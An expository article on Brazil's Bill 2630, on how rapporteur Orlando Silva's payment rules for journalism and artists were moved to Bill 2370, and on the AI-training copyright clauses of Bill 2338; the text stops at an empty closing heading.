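# Orlando Silva and the removal of payment for journalism and artists from Brazil's Bill 2630

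## What Orlando Silva's draft of Bill 2630 would have made platforms pay for

Bill 2630/2020, known in Brazil as the Fake News Bill, is a proposal to regulate large social networks, search engines and messaging services. The Senate passed it in 2020 as a measure against disinformation. By April 2023 the version before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, also contained one article that would have made platforms pay news companies for journalism, and another that would have made platforms and streaming services pay the owners of rights in music, films and other works. Later that year Orlando Silva, the deputy in charge of the bill, agreed to remove both articles, and they moved to Bill 2370/2019, on copyright. A similar dispute then arose over Bill 2338/2023, on artificial intelligence, this time about the works that developers use to train AI systems.

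That deputy is Orlando Silva, who represents São Paulo for the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB). He was the bill's rapporteur, the legislator who studies a bill, negotiates changes and writes the text put to the vote. The term he won in 2022 runs until the end of January 2027. São Paulo elected its 70 deputies for the next term on 4 October 2026, and Agência Brasil's full list of the winners, *Eleições 2026* (2026), does not include him.

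### How the draft reached the floor

A rapporteur in the Chamber can recommend a bill as it stands, amend it, or propose a substitute, a complete rewrite that replaces the original if deputies approve it. Silva (2023) proposed a substitute in *Parecer proferido em Plenário ao Projeto de Lei nº 2.630, de 2020*. It replaced the Senate's seven chapters with sixteen and included ideas from dozens of related bills. The Senate's version had no chapter on payment, so both payment articles originated in the Chamber.

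Committees normally examine a bill before the full Chamber votes on it, and in April 2021 Bill 2630 still had three to go through. An urgency vote lets the full Chamber proceed without waiting for them. Deputies approved urgency on Tuesday 25 April 2023, and only two caucuses, Novo and the Liberal Party, resisted, according to Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers the legislature. Silva filed his text shortly after ten that Thursday night. The site expected the vote the following Tuesday, which left deputies a holiday weekend to read the final wording. If the Chamber had approved the bill, it would have gone back to the Senate for a review of the Chamber's changes.

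The rest of the draft would have made platforms assess the risks their services create, act against content that amounts to serious crimes such as terrorism or attacks on democracy, explain their moderation decisions and disclose who pays for advertising. A platform that broke the law could have been fined up to 10% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infraction, or temporarily suspended.

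### Article 32: payment for news

The payment provisions came out of two separate complaints. News outlets wanted money for articles that platforms show to users, while musicians, actors, directors and screenwriters wanted money for works that people stream. Silva put the two claims in separate, consecutive chapters.

The basic rule in Article 32 would have made platforms pay news companies for the journalistic content the platforms used, whether text, video, audio or image. Article 5 defines "content" but not "journalistic content" or "use". The missing definition of "use" matters more. Congresso em Foco reported that the bill provided for payment for journalism reproduced on social networks, but Silva's word was *utilizados*, "used", which could mean a full copy, a headline with two lines of summary in search results, or a bare link.

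Payment would come from the companies covered by Article 2, which are social networks, search engines and instant messaging services with an average of more than 10 million monthly users in Brazil. The bill excludes smaller platforms, online shops, non-profit encyclopedias, scientific repositories, open-source software platforms, closed video meetings, and gaming and betting sites. Silva exempted private and encrypted conversations from the chapters on liability and moderation, but not from the news chapter. He also offered no way to count the articles people share on messaging services when nobody else can read their messages.

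An outlet must be a legal entity to receive money, though a one-person company qualifies. The outlet must be at least 24 months old, produce original journalism regularly and professionally, and have a physical address and a responsible editor in Brazil. There is no minimum staff or revenue.

Silva's draft would have let a platform and a news company agree on the amount, the payment model and the length of the deal, with no set tariff or formula. News companies, including those in the same group, could bargain jointly. If negotiation proved unworkable, the dispute would go to arbitration. Silva left open who could demand arbitration, who would appoint the arbitrators and what they should base an award on.

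Silva added two safeguards to stop platforms from avoiding payment. Cade, Brazil's competition authority, would act against any platform that abused a dominant position in the negotiations, and platforms could not remove journalism to escape the obligation. A platform that kept news online but pushed it far down the feed would arguably have complied with the ban on removal, because Silva's definition of content moderation treats removal and reduced reach as different things. An annual outside audit might have exposed this tactic, since auditors would have had to examine how algorithms affect the visibility of journalism.

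Under the draft, users who read or share journalism without a commercial purpose must not bear the cost of the payment. This rule does not settle whether a platform owes payment for journalism that these users share.

Silva's draft left almost everything else to regulation: the criteria for payment, how amounts would be calculated, how negotiations would be conducted and disputes handled, transparency, and the support due to national, regional, local and independent journalism. Silva named no body to write these rules and set no deadline for them. Article 32 would have taken effect 90 days after publication, quite possibly before any of the rules existed.

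### Article 31: payment for music, film and other protected works

Article 31, on copyright and related rights (similar rights held by performers, record producers and broadcasters), covers payment to artists. Its opening rule likewise requires platforms to pay rights holders for the protected content they use, in any format. The rule expressly includes music and audiovisual works, along with everything else protected by Brazil's 1998 copyright law.

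The bill covers streaming services only for the purposes of this article. It is unclear which of them would have had to pay, because Silva's explanation conflicts with his draft. In the explanation, on-demand services are covered however many users they have, but Article 2 of the draft applies its threshold of 10 million users to every item on its list, including streaming. A small streaming service could have cited Article 2 to refuse payment. It is also unclear whether streaming services could have been fined, because the fines apply to "providers", and Article 5 defines these as social networks, search engines and messaging services, without mentioning streaming.

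Rights holders should negotiate where possible through collective management associations, which license works and collect payment for many owners at once. These associations would negotiate the amounts, payment model and duration. Silva had given no starting point for the sum in the case of news, but here negotiators would take into account all the revenue, including advertising, that a service earns from content consumed in Brazil or made by Brazilian citizens. Read literally, this would include revenue from a Brazilian song that people play in Portugal. A platform could not pay less because it booked the revenue abroad, even where tax law allows it to do so.

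The article would also have required services to detect and neutralise automated accounts that distort rankings and playlists. It would have barred services from secretly making particular works or recordings come up more or less often to steer payment towards companies in their own group or commercial partners. The draft again left criteria, amounts and disputes to regulation, this time by "the competent body", which Silva did not name. Article 31 would have come into force on the day of publication.

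Artists had campaigned for the provision, but the money would have gone to the rights holder, which is often a company rather than the person who made the work. An actor or screenwriter who had signed the economic rights over to a producer could not have counted on a share, because Silva's draft gave performers and authors no separate claim that they would keep after signing such a contract.

### A regional news story, linked and then copied

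Suppose a five-year-old news site in the interior of Pará, with its own editor and office, publishes an investigation into a local hospital. A reader posts the link on a social network with 50 million users in Brazil. The site qualifies for payment, the network is large enough to owe it, and the reader owes nothing. But the network has to pay only if displaying a link counts as "using" the article. The site could argue that the bill would have little need to protect users from the cost of sharing if sharing never created a cost. The network could answer that a link only sends readers to the site. The wording allows both readings, and regulation would have had to choose between them. The same uncertainty applies to the headline, photograph and opening line that networks usually show around a link.

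If the network copied the whole investigation onto its own pages, that would be use on any reading, and the network would have to pay the site a price set by agreement or by an arbitrator. The investigation is also a copyrighted text, and Article 31 applies to text, so the site, or the reporter if she kept her rights, might have a further claim for the same copy. Silva wrote no rule for this overlap. He also left it unclear whether payment would give the network permission to copy or whether the site could still refuse.

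### Silva's reasons for making platforms pay

In the long opinion that accompanies the draft, Silva gives each of the two payment chapters only a short paragraph. He describes the duty to pay but hardly argues for it. He comes closest to giving a reason when he says the regulation should cover the valuing of "professional national, regional, local and independent journalism".

His case for the bill as a whole is fuller. He writes that an abundance of information has made attention scarce, that false news is one of the tools people use to capture it, and that Congress urgently needs to "rebalance the digital environment". He also complains that court rulings in the United States gave platforms editorial rights without the matching duties of traditional media. He does not use these points to argue for payment in the opinion, though a reader could argue from them that if false news is winning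 the contest for attention, money for professional newsrooms is part of the remedy.

At a hearing in August 2021, according to Silva's summary, the journalist Marcelo Rech defended the profession as a counterweight to the fake news that spreads through the big technology companies. *Relatório sobre remuneração do jornalismo pelas plataformas digitais* (von Bülow, 2024) summarizes a more economic argument for making platforms pay. The study was written for the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which sets guidelines for the internet in Brazil. According to those who want platforms to pay, news producers depend more and more on platforms for their audience and advertising, receive too little for the use of their work, and cannot negotiate on even terms unless the state intervenes.

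Article 32 fits this economic argument well, since joint bargaining, arbitration and the role for Cade would all help a party in a weak negotiating position. It is less suited to fighting disinformation, because the amounts would depend on deals between companies and no clause rewards accuracy.

### Who would receive the money

Even people who agreed that platforms should pay disagreed about who should be paid. In negotiations, a large media group has the advantage of a big audience and good lawyers, which a small digital outlet lacks. Von Bülow warns that free negotiation in Brazil could further concentrate resources and power in a few hands. Opponents of Bill 2630 turned this worry into the charge that the bill favoured Globo, the country's largest media group.

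Silva's draft partly addressed the worry about small outlets. It did not screen outlets by number of employees or turnover, as proposals elsewhere often do. Critics object that such tests shut out individuals and small businesses. The draft would have let small outlets bargain together, and the regulation would have had to ensure fair dealing between platforms and news companies without harming small and medium-sized ones. But the draft addressed fairness only between platforms and outlets, and did not say how the money should be divided between large and small outlets. It set no guaranteed minimum, cap or reserved share. It also let companies in the same group bargain together, which is most useful to large groups.

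The 24-month rule works against newcomers. Von Bülow reports that critics say age requirements penalise new kinds of news business, while the absence of any professional test could allow the disinformation industry to be paid. Requiring two years of existence and a physical address is a crude filter, because it excludes serious start-ups but admits any propagandist willing to wait. The requirement of professional production might keep the propagandist out, but Silva did not define "professionally" either.

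Platforms would not pay journalists directly. Some people in the debate want them to, and others consider that unworkable. Under Article 32, a freelancer might qualify as an outlet, but only if she had a registered company. Staff reporters would depend on their employers, who would have no duty to share the money.

A public fund financed by platforms would avoid some of these difficulties. Von Bülow writes that this proposal has competed with mandatory bargaining in Brazil since 2021. Platforms would contribute whether or not they carried any news, so nobody would have to define "use", and the fund could support journalism as a whole as well as particular outlets. Critics fear that the government of the day could use the fund to restrict independent reporting. Silva's draft had no such fund, and an outlet's payment would have depended on the deal it could get.

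## Why Orlando Silva took the payment rules out of Bill 2630

Silva expected the payment rules, Articles 31 and 32, to pass more easily in a separate bill, and the rest of Bill 2630 to pass more easily without them. He explained this in public on 6 May 2023, four days after asking the Chamber to postpone its vote. The artists' article moved first, in May, and the journalism article had followed by August. The Chamber still did not vote on Bill 2630, and in April 2024 its president set Silva's text aside.

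### The vote that Silva postponed

The Chamber approved urgency for the bill on 25 April, according to the official summary of the session, *Sumário da Sessão nº 55.2023* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023), though Brasil de Fato gives the date as 28 April and Correio Braziliense (2023) as 2 May. The vote was 238 to 192, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Câmara aprova urgência do PL das Fake News*, and came a year after a similar request had narrowly failed.

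Those 238 votes overstate the bill's support. Leaders of several parties, including the MDB, the PSD and Republicanos, told the Chamber they had agreed to approve urgency first and vote on the content later, so a deputy could vote for urgency and still oppose the bill. If 24 of the 238 had changed sides, the bill would have lost.

Payment for journalism had been in Silva's drafts since at least 2022, but the artists' claim was more recent. On the day of the urgency vote, the deputy Felipe Carreras was still asking for copyright payment to go into the bill. Two days later, the bill included it as Article 31. Around the same time, the singers Frejat and Marisa Monte and the actors Glória Pires, Isabel Fillardis and Caio Blat went to Congress to lobby party leaders and Arthur Lira, the president of the Chamber. Brasil de Fato reported that the producer Paula Lavigne's collective, 342 Artes,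 had organised the group.

The artists asked for a general update of the payment rules, not just one article in a bill about platforms, and according to Congresso em Foco this contributed to the idea of splitting the bill. The payment rules could go into Bill 2370, which Jandira Feghali, a deputy from Silva's own party, had proposed in 2019.

On 2 May, the day set for the vote, Silva asked Lira to take Bill 2630 off the agenda. In the official transcript, *Notas Taquigráficas* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023), he says most caucuses had been willing to vote that day, but that he had received more suggestions than he had time to examine. Lira consulted the party leaders, and those of the largest blocs accepted the delay.

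Correio Braziliense reported that Silva took the rules out because he feared defeat. In Congresso em Foco's *Pressão de evangélicos sobre PL das Fake News foi recado para Lira*, a deputy from the evangelical caucus claims the credit, saying that a colleague had spent the weekend in Brasília telephoning deputies and that the bill would have lost. Silva came close to conceding the point the next day, when he said in the same outlet's *Para relator, PL das Fake News só passa se conservadores apoiarem*, "To approve the text we will need conservative votes."

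### The argument at Festival 3i

On 6 May Silva spoke in Rio de Janeiro at Festival 3i, an event run by Ajor, an association of digital news outlets. He said he had discussed removing both payment articles with party leaders earlier that week. Congresso em Foco, which has a seat on Ajor's council, reported his argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Payment for journalism, like the more recent change to copyright law in favour of artists, is relatively secondary to the way platforms operate.
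2. The core of Bill 2630 is a change in the platforms' legal liability.
3. Separating payment from Bill 2630 may therefore make payment easier to approve.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption Silva did not state, that platforms fight hardest over liability and that the payment rules were being held back because they were in the same bill as the liability rules. There is some support for this. Von Bülow recounts that at a hearing in 2021, representatives of Google and Facebook said their companies earned very little from journalism.

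But a company can earn little from news and still resist paying for it. Google and Facebook opposed the payment rule at that same hearing. By 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, had decided not to renew its deals under Australia's news bargaining code and not to submit to a similar law in Canada. If news matters little to a platform, the platform can also do without it, which weakens the news companies' bargaining position. So even if Silva's first premise is true, it gives little reason to expect an easy vote on journalism.

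According to Congresso em Foco, Silva also thought the split would help Bill 2630 itself. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for payment. If the companies cared most about liability, they would still have their main reason to fight a bill that dropped payment but kept the liability rules. The split could help Bill 2630 only by winning over people who objected specifically to payment, most visibly those who called it the "Globo bill".

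### The charge that this was a "Globo bill"

Supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro said the payment rules existed to benefit Globo. Two deputies from his Liberal Party argued this on the floor on 2 May. Luiz Lima described the dispute as a fight over the advertising market, in which Globo had lost its audience to Google and wanted protection. Paulo Bilynskyj said the left wanted "to put money in Globo's hands" and stop the right from winning elections again.

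Some critics on the left also said the bill served Globo, but they objected to media concentration. In a later example, published in Agência Pública's *Resposta O manual das Big Techs para impedir leis de remuneração* (2025), a critic who invokes the democratisation of the media writes that Bill 2630 served Globo and the broadcasters, and that Abert, the broadcasters' association, directly influenced the drafting. The critic mainly objects to a fund that would have moved digital advertising money to the "old media", although Silva's April draft had no fund.

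Silva answered both camps at Festival 3i, and he was harsher with the left. He called Globo's name "a password to activate the most primitive instincts" of people who consider themselves left-wing and do not reason. He said they call it the Globo bill and everyone gets scared, and he added, "I ask where that is written."

Article 32 contained no such provision, but the critics had a better case for worrying about who would benefit from the negotiations. Congress's advisory council on the media, the Conselho de Comunicação Social, wrote in *Recomendação CCS nº /2024* (2024) that Silva had negotiated the inclusion of journalism directly with representatives of media companies. Globo's representatives had argued for free negotiation followed by compulsory arbitration, according to von Bülow, and Article 32 came close to that model. Ajor, Silva's host at the festival, had also warned that the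 proposal could concentrate the market further.

### Artists in May, journalists by August

Silva spoke on 6 May as if both articles would be removed from the bill together. Four days later, Feghali announced the removal of only the one on payment for artists. In Congresso em Foco's *Câmara desmembra remuneração de artistas do PL das Fake News* (2023), she says that it would move to Bill 2370, where it would be easier to approve, and that deputies would turn to the controversy over Bill 2630 afterwards. Leaders of pro-government parties had agreed to change Silva's text on this point, so the decision was not his alone.

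Feghali was much less sure than Silva had been about removing payment for journalism. She said that it could stay in Bill 2630, and that she and her colleagues were still weighing whether removing it would help or harm journalism. Congresso em Foco described the artists' reform as having consensus, whereas payment for journalism faced strong resistance in the Chamber because of pressure from the technology companies. This suggests that Silva's argument worked better for artists than for the press.

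Journalists' groups meanwhile wanted a different rule. Samira Castro, president of the National Federation of Journalists (Fenaj), told Brasil de Fato that platforms should pay the journalists who produce the content, not just the companies. Moving Article 32 unchanged would not have met that demand.

The position shifted within two weeks. Before a vote planned for 23 May, which did not take place, Congresso em Foco's *Remuneração de artistas por plataformas digitais pode ser votada na terça* described Bill 2370 as covering both artists and journalism, and Feghali was now discussing how to include small outlets and individual journalists. The written text came on 12 August, when Elmar Nascimento, the bill's rapporteur, filed a version that included journalism. The Conselho de Comunicação Social called the transfer of the payment rules a political agreement to ease the passage of Bill 2630,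 and said that rules on digital advertising had moved as well.

### Why Bill 2630 still did not pass

On 15 May Lira said that Bill 2630 would return to the floor "sooner or later" and that Silva needed time. At the end of the year Silva still hoped for a vote after the recess. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, attacked the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes over the blocking of accounts. Three days later Lira and the Chamber's leadership removed Silva as rapporteur, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's delay on internet regulation bill fuels far-right hate speech*. Lira said the bill was "doomed to go nowhere", von Bülow reports, and announced a working group to prepare a new proposal.

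Moving the payment rules into a separate bill did not get Bill 2630 passed. Deputies never voted on a text without those rules, so the effect of removing them was not tested. When Silva appeared before the Conselho de Comunicação Social, he could not say which text would go to the floor. The separate payment bill, Bill 2370, did not pass quickly either, and it returned to the ordinary committee procedure in September 2023.

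The speeches of 2 May suggest that payment was a minor part of the opposition's case. Seventeen deputies spoke against the bill before Silva asked for the delay, and most of them warned of censorship or threats to free speech. Only Lima and Bilynskyj tied the bill to money for Globo, and nobody complained about paying artists. Most of these objections would have applied equally to a bill without Articles 31 and 32. But deputies often speak for their voters' benefit, so the speeches cannot show what moved the undecided.

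Silva had already tried removing a disputed provision. He wanted an autonomous authority to supervise the platforms, but he took it out of the text he filed on 27 April. At Festival 3i he defended the idea but admitted that it could not pass because opponents had branded it a "ministry of truth". The deputies Marcos Pollon and José Medeiros were still using that phrase on 2 May, even though the authority was gone. Its removal also left open how the law would be enforced, and Silva told the Chamber that he had spent the day considering other ways to enforce it. Removing the payment rules might not have ended the talk of a Globo bill either, but it left no such gap in the rest of the text.

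Silva mostly blames the platforms. On 1 May Google placed a line against the bill on its search page, linking to an article opposing it. The following week Telegram sent all its users in Brazil a message criticising the bill, and had to publish a retraction after Moraes intervened. Silva told Brasil de Fato on 12 May that the companies were trying to bring Congress to its knees. In October, in Congresso em Foco's *Big techs praticaram abuso de poder contra PL das Fake News* (2023), he accused them of abusing their economic power. The Conselho de Comunicação Social also singles out pressure from the large platforms among the reasons the bill stalled after Silva announced the removal of the journalism article.

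The official reaction to Google probably strengthened the censorship charge. On 2 May the deputy Daniela Reinehr cited a threatened fine of R$1 million an hour against the company as proof that censorship had already begun. The lobbying and the censorship charge reinforced each other, so they are hard to separate as explanations for the removal.

At Festival 3i, Silva also complained that the government should have worked harder for the bill. He did not elaborate, saying that as a member of the governing coalition he did not want people to call him a "traitor". His complaint is plausible, given how many votes he needed from outside the left, but he did not say how many more votes a greater effort would have won.

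Bill 2630 may also have lost some allies through the split. Media companies had supported putting payment in the bill in 2021 because it was already well advanced in Congress, and the artists had gained access to Lira. Once their claims moved to Bill 2370, both groups had less reason to work for Bill 2630. This could help explain why the bill did not recover after 2 May, but it cannot explain the failure that day, when both articles were still in the text and the votes were already in doubt. There is also little direct evidence that either group withdrew its support. On 12 May Silva was still describing civil society as united behind the bill and predicting a majority.

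He does not seem to have said publicly whether the split was a mistake. After losing the role of rapporteur, he objected to restarting the debate from zero, because "the controversies we have today will continue tomorrow". According to Band Amazonas, he has also said that passing Bill 2630 would not end the fight against disinformation, and that the fight must include funding for public and plural journalism. At Festival 3i he had called payment secondary to the platforms' business, but he could still have thought it important for the press.

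## What became of the payment rules in Bill 2370/2019

The payment rules taken out of Bill 2630 went into Bill 2370/2019, which Jandira Feghali had proposed as a general overhaul of Brazil's 1998 copyright law. In August 2023 Elmar Nascimento, the rapporteur for the floor vote, dropped most of her proposals and filed a much shorter text about payment.

### Feghali's bill before the split

Feghali's original bill would have changed more than 40 articles of the copyright law and added more than 20 provisions, according to Brasil de Fato. The Chamber's Culture Committee approved it in 2019, but it stalled until the artists' campaign revived it.

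Much of the bill widened what people could do with a work without permission. Souza (2025), in *Relatório Técnico Conclusivo*, lists among these uses private copies of legally obtained works, digital loans by libraries and screenings by non-profit film clubs. Feghali also wanted an open clause allowing similar uses that served fundamental rights and did not compete with sales of the work. Dalton Morato, representing the book-rights association ABDR, told the Chamber's Communication Committee that this clause violated the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. He also cited a 2019 note in which the federal government's copyright office declared itself "absolutely" against the bill.

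Under Feghali's proposal, a rights holder who found a work online could notify the company hosting it and ask for removal or payment, even if a user had uploaded the work. Only companies that made works available professionally and for profit in Brazil would have had to pay.

In its original form, Bill 2370 let the press reproduce factual reports as long as it credited the source. None of its provisions were meant to pay news organisations until Nascimento's substitute text added payment for journalism.

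Feghali accepted the cuts. In May 2023 she told Brasil de Fato that deputies would have to "mutilate" her text because copyright involved too many interests for the whole bill to pass. She said artists most wanted payment for digital use. By August, according to Congresso em Foco's *PL dos direitos autorais ganha novo fôlego*, she and Nascimento were removing as many contentious articles as they could.

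### Payment for music and film in Nascimento's text

Nascimento filed his substitute on 12 August 2023. Its provisions for artists would have added two chapters to the copyright law, one on audiovisual works on the internet and the other on music.

The companies that pay are "providers", which Nascimento defined as social networks, on-demand services and any other online business whose model involves using protected works. His definition sets no minimum number of users, which settles the doubt Silva's draft left about small streaming services.

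For films and series, the new right would belong to the work's authors, the performers and the audiovisual producer. Nascimento added screenwriters to the legally recognised authors. Providers would owe payment even when a user had put the work online. Creators would keep the right even after signing a contract that transferred their rights to someone else, unless the contract expressly provided for this payment. This protection, which Silva's Article 31 lacked, has a weakness, since a producer or platform could write the payment into its standard contract and have the actor sign it away.

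The bill sets no tariff, so the parties would agree on an amount under principles of reasonableness, proportionality and good faith. Providers could pay the rights holder directly or through collective management associations, and would have to act diligently and transparently. No payment would be due for works whose copyright has expired.

### Payment for journalism in Nascimento's text

Nascimento put the payment rules for journalism in a different law, the Marco Civil da Internet, which has set the basic rules for the internet in Brazil since 2014. Oliveira (2024) points out that Nascimento did not call the payment copyright, even though it was in a copyright bill.

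There were good legal reasons for a separate duty to pay under the internet law, since it avoids the question of which articles count as protected works. As Oliveira explains, Brazilian lawyers disagree about whether a plain news report is original enough for copyright protection, and the 1998 law lets newspapers reprint each other's news with credit. The Superior Court of Justice has ruled for a newspaper against a clippings company, but it also said that nobody can own the facts.

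The duty to pay applies to platforms with more than 2 million users in Brazil, compared with 10 million in Silva's draft. An outlet must still be a legal entity and meet most of Silva's other conditions, but it needs to have existed for only 12 months, instead of 24. Individual journalists would have had six months to set up a company, according to *Atualmente, apenas empresas de tecnologia lucram com conteúdo*, an Agência Brasil report published in ABCD Jornal.

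Nascimento also filled two gaps in Silva's draft. He defined journalistic content as mainly informative material on facts, opinions and events, generally of public interest, that respects the profession's ethical standards. And he named three criteria for the amount:

- how much original journalism the outlet produces;
- how large an audience that journalism has on the platforms themselves;
- how many journalists the outlet has on its payroll.

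Platforms and news outlets would negotiate in good faith, and the outlets could bargain collectively, whereas artists would go through collective management associations. If talks failed, the dispute would go to a private arbitration chamber or a federal body. Supporters of the text expected the federal body to be cheap enough for small outlets. Journalism shared in private messages or kept in cloud storage would be exempt, so platforms would not have to count content they cannot see.

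The payroll criterion rewards outlets for hiring, which partly addresses the complaint by Fenaj, the journalists' federation, that only companies would benefit. It does nothing for freelancers, and all three criteria favour large newsrooms. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders warned that the money could go to the biggest producers and miss regional and specialist outlets. João Brant, the government's secretary for digital policy, replied that audience and volume were hard to avoid as criteria but that regulation could add others. More than 100 organisations and small outlets, including the digital news association Ajor, supported the bill anyway, saying the new version had resolved or softened most of their objections.

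### Who gains when someone streams a song

When Senator Randolfe Rodrigues proposed a similar law, in the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei* (2024), he described how money from streaming a song is currently divided. The record label licenses the recording to the streaming service and gets a large share of the revenue, while the composer gets a very small share. The singer gets nothing for the public performance of the recording, although she would be paid if a radio station played it. Anything she earns from streaming depends on her contract with the label.

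The singer would have gained the most from Nascimento's text. As a holder of related rights, she would have had a direct claim to payment from the streaming service. The composer would have gained less, because the Superior Court of Justice had already recognised streaming as public performance. Nascimento wanted to write that into the law, which would have made the composer's claim against the same service firmer. The label also counts as an original rights holder, but it had little to gain because it can already charge for its licence.

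As under Silva's draft, the singer could still have gone unpaid if she had signed her rights away. For films, performers would have kept their claim to the new payment if their contract did not mention it. A singer would have needed the same protection in the music chapter.

Souza's summary of Nascimento's text includes no rule on whether the service or the label would bear the cost of the singer's new payment. If the service owes the label R$50 and the new payment is R$5, the service could pay R$55 in total, or it could take the R$5 out of the label's money. Rodrigues chose the second option in his own bill, and would have fined labels that refused the deduction.

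### Would paying for links threaten the open internet?

Three days after Nascimento filed his text, the digital economy chamber camara-e.net, whose members include Google, Facebook and TikTok, attacked it. In a note that Congresso em Foco published in full, the chamber called the payment a kind of "tax" on links and shared content. It argued that a compulsory charge could disrupt the advertising model that keeps platforms free, discourage people from sharing and hurt small businesses that promote themselves online. Earlier that month, in *Debate sobre PL 2370/2019 precisa incluir representantes da economia digital*, the chamber had also complained that deputies were listening to broadcasters and artists but not to its members.

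The comparison with a tax is weak because the money would go to news companies and rights holders, not to the state, and the companies would negotiate the amount. Platforms could not charge users who share journalism for non-commercial purposes. Nascimento argued that without a law, large technology companies interpret the copyright rules as they like and pay little or nothing.

The chamber's objection about uncertainty was stronger. Nascimento, like Silva, tied payment to the "use" of journalism. Meta objected that publishers choose to post their articles on Facebook, so it was unclear what the company was supposed to be using. Barbosa understood the duty to pay to cover what platforms do on their own initiative, such as running Google News or a news tab on YouTube. On her reading, a platform might owe nothing when a reader posts a link. Nascimento would have answered much of the objection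 if he had written that into the text.

Meta also said that news makes up less than 3% of what people see in the Facebook feed. If that figure is right, paying for news seems unlikely to end free social networks. But the chamber was also worried about paying for photos, videos and music, which the figure does not cover.

Australia and Canada had already tested the objection for news. Australia's 2021 code encourages platforms to make deals with news companies under the threat of compulsory arbitration, which the authorities may activate. A former head of the country's competition authority estimated that the deals brought in well over US$140 million a year. Ajor's criticism was that large media companies got lucrative contracts while many smaller ones could not start negotiating. Von Bülow reports that by February 2024 Meta had announced it would close its Facebook News tab in Australia.

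Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023. Two months later, Meta blocked news links on Facebook and Instagram there. Google threatened to remove news links from its search results, but then agreed to pay US$73.5 million a year into a fund for news organisations (Congresso em Foco, *Sem acordo, remuneração do jornalismo por plataformas patina no Congresso*, 2023).

Google's deal shows that a platform can pay for news and keep linking to it. The deal's fixed annual sum is also very different from a tax on each link. But Meta's block shows that readers can lose links to news under a payment law if a company would rather drop news than pay. Nascimento tried to prevent this by forbidding platforms to remove journalism in bad faith to avoid payment. This probably would not have stopped Meta, which could have argued that an openly announced ban on all news was a business decision.

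### The record companies and the artists

The record industry objected for a different reason. ABMI and Pro-Música Brasil (2023), which represent independent labels and the largest record groups, asked deputies in a letter on 14 August to vote against the bill. They said Nascimento had consulted only artists and that his text would put Brazil out of line with how digital music works everywhere else. Camara-e.net also complained that the new payments for related rights took no account of existing streaming contracts.

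This fairly describes what the text would do, but artists considered those contracts to be the problem. In an opinion article, Paula Vergueiro and Victor Drummond, lawyers who work with associations representing audiovisual creators, wrote that platforms impose standard terms that creators cannot negotiate. Some contracts cover technologies that do not exist yet. The lawyers argued that only a right to payment set in law would help people who have to sign such contracts to work. The labels' complaint about consultation is harder to dismiss, since a new payment to singers could come out of the labels' share.

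Vergueiro and Drummond were also dissatisfied with the bill, writing that the published drafts did not contain what artists had asked for. They supported passing it only if the text guaranteed payment and protected creators from terms they could not negotiate. The weakness in Nascimento's protection against transfer contracts helps explain their concern. Rodrigues later closed that gap in his Senate bill by making the right impossible to waive or transfer.

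### Back to committee

Deputies had planned to vote in the week of 8 August, then in the following weeks. Feghali said the main resistance came from streaming services, and Congresso em Foco named Netflix, Spotify and Globoplay. Critics had accused Globo, which owns Globoplay, of writing the payment rules for its own benefit, but Globo would also have had to pay under them. Search engines and social networks opposed payment for journalism, as they had in Bill 2630.

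Silva had expected payment to pass more easily on its own, but the platforms still opposed the new bill, which also drew opposition from the record companies. The deputy Carol Dartora told Congresso em Foco that payment for journalism had been seen in Bill 2630 as a *jabuti*, the Brazilian term for a provision unrelated to the rest of a bill. Nascimento's text still mixed subjects, combining that payment with copyright and rules on digital advertising.

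In September 2023 the bill returned to the ordinary procedure, without an agreement to vote on it. It went to the Communication Committee, where Fred Linhares, its rapporteur before Nascimento, became rapporteur again. Souza writes that the committees had approved Nascimento's text in August, but this conflicts with the Conselho de Comunicação Social's *Parecer sobre o PL 2370/2019 e apensados* of 2 October 2023.

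In that opinion, the council neither endorsed nor rejected the bill. It asked for a wider public debate, partly because the text could still change. It wanted a clearer definition of which platforms would pay, and cited Bill 2630, where the rules had originated, as the model. It also wanted criteria that would not reward clickbait or disinformation, and warned that platforms might remove news, as they had abroad.

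Silva had no formal role in Bill 2370 and does not appear to have publicly defended or criticised Nascimento's text. Feghali, Nascimento and Brant argued for it.

In December Congress postponed the matter until 2024. By May of that year Linhares had still not presented a report, according to the Conselho de Comunicação Social. Oliveira found in 2024 that the journalism rules had since moved again, in wording similar to Nascimento's, to Bill 1354/2021, which deals only with payment for news. Artists' payment stayed in the copyright bill, which was still pending when Souza reviewed it in 2025.

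## Payment for AI training in Bill 2338/2023, and Orlando Silva's part in the debate

While Bill 2370 waited in committee, senators added another payment requirement to Bill 2338/2023, which regulates artificial intelligence. Under the text they passed on 10 December 2024, companies would have to pay for the protected works they use to train AI systems. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that a group of artists came to watch the vote with Paula Lavigne, whose collective had organised the artists' lobbying over Bill 2630.

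### Disclosure, refusal and payment

The copyright section runs from Article 62 to Article 66. Article 62 would require developers to publish a summary of the protected content they use. The rest of the section depends on this summary, because a novelist who does not know that a company has copied her book cannot object or ask for payment. Sérgio Branco, a director of the technology policy institute ITS Rio, wanted a minimum technical standard to make the summary machine-readable. But according to a presentation in the files of the Câmara dos Deputados, the article could force developers to reveal sensitive information about their datasets.

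Article 63 makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of content. Brasil de Fato reported that it covers research, journalism and education, as long as the source is legitimate and the use is not commercial and does not harm authors' rights. Branco suggested that whether the use competes with the normal sale of the work may matter more than whether it is commercial. The two tests can give different results. A company that trains a forecasting model on a climate database makes money without replacing anybody's writing, while a non-profit's free chatbot could put a dictionary publisher out of business.

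Outside this exception, Article 64 lets rights holders forbid developers to use their works. Article 65 requires "AI agents", the bill's term for companies that develop, distribute or apply AI systems, to pay rights holders when they use protected content in mining, training or development. Diogo Cortiz, an AI researcher at the university PUC-SP, pointed out that engineers now use the term for software that acts with some autonomy. A company would owe the money even if the rights holder had never objected, whereas under an opt-out it could use the work for free unless the rights holder objected.

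Article 66 protects people's image and voice, and according to Brasil de Fato any use of them would need prior consent. This right belongs to the person and is separate from copyright in a performance. The actor Glória Pires could rely on it against a fake advertisement in which she seems to sell medicine, even if nobody had copied one of her films.

### What Silva did

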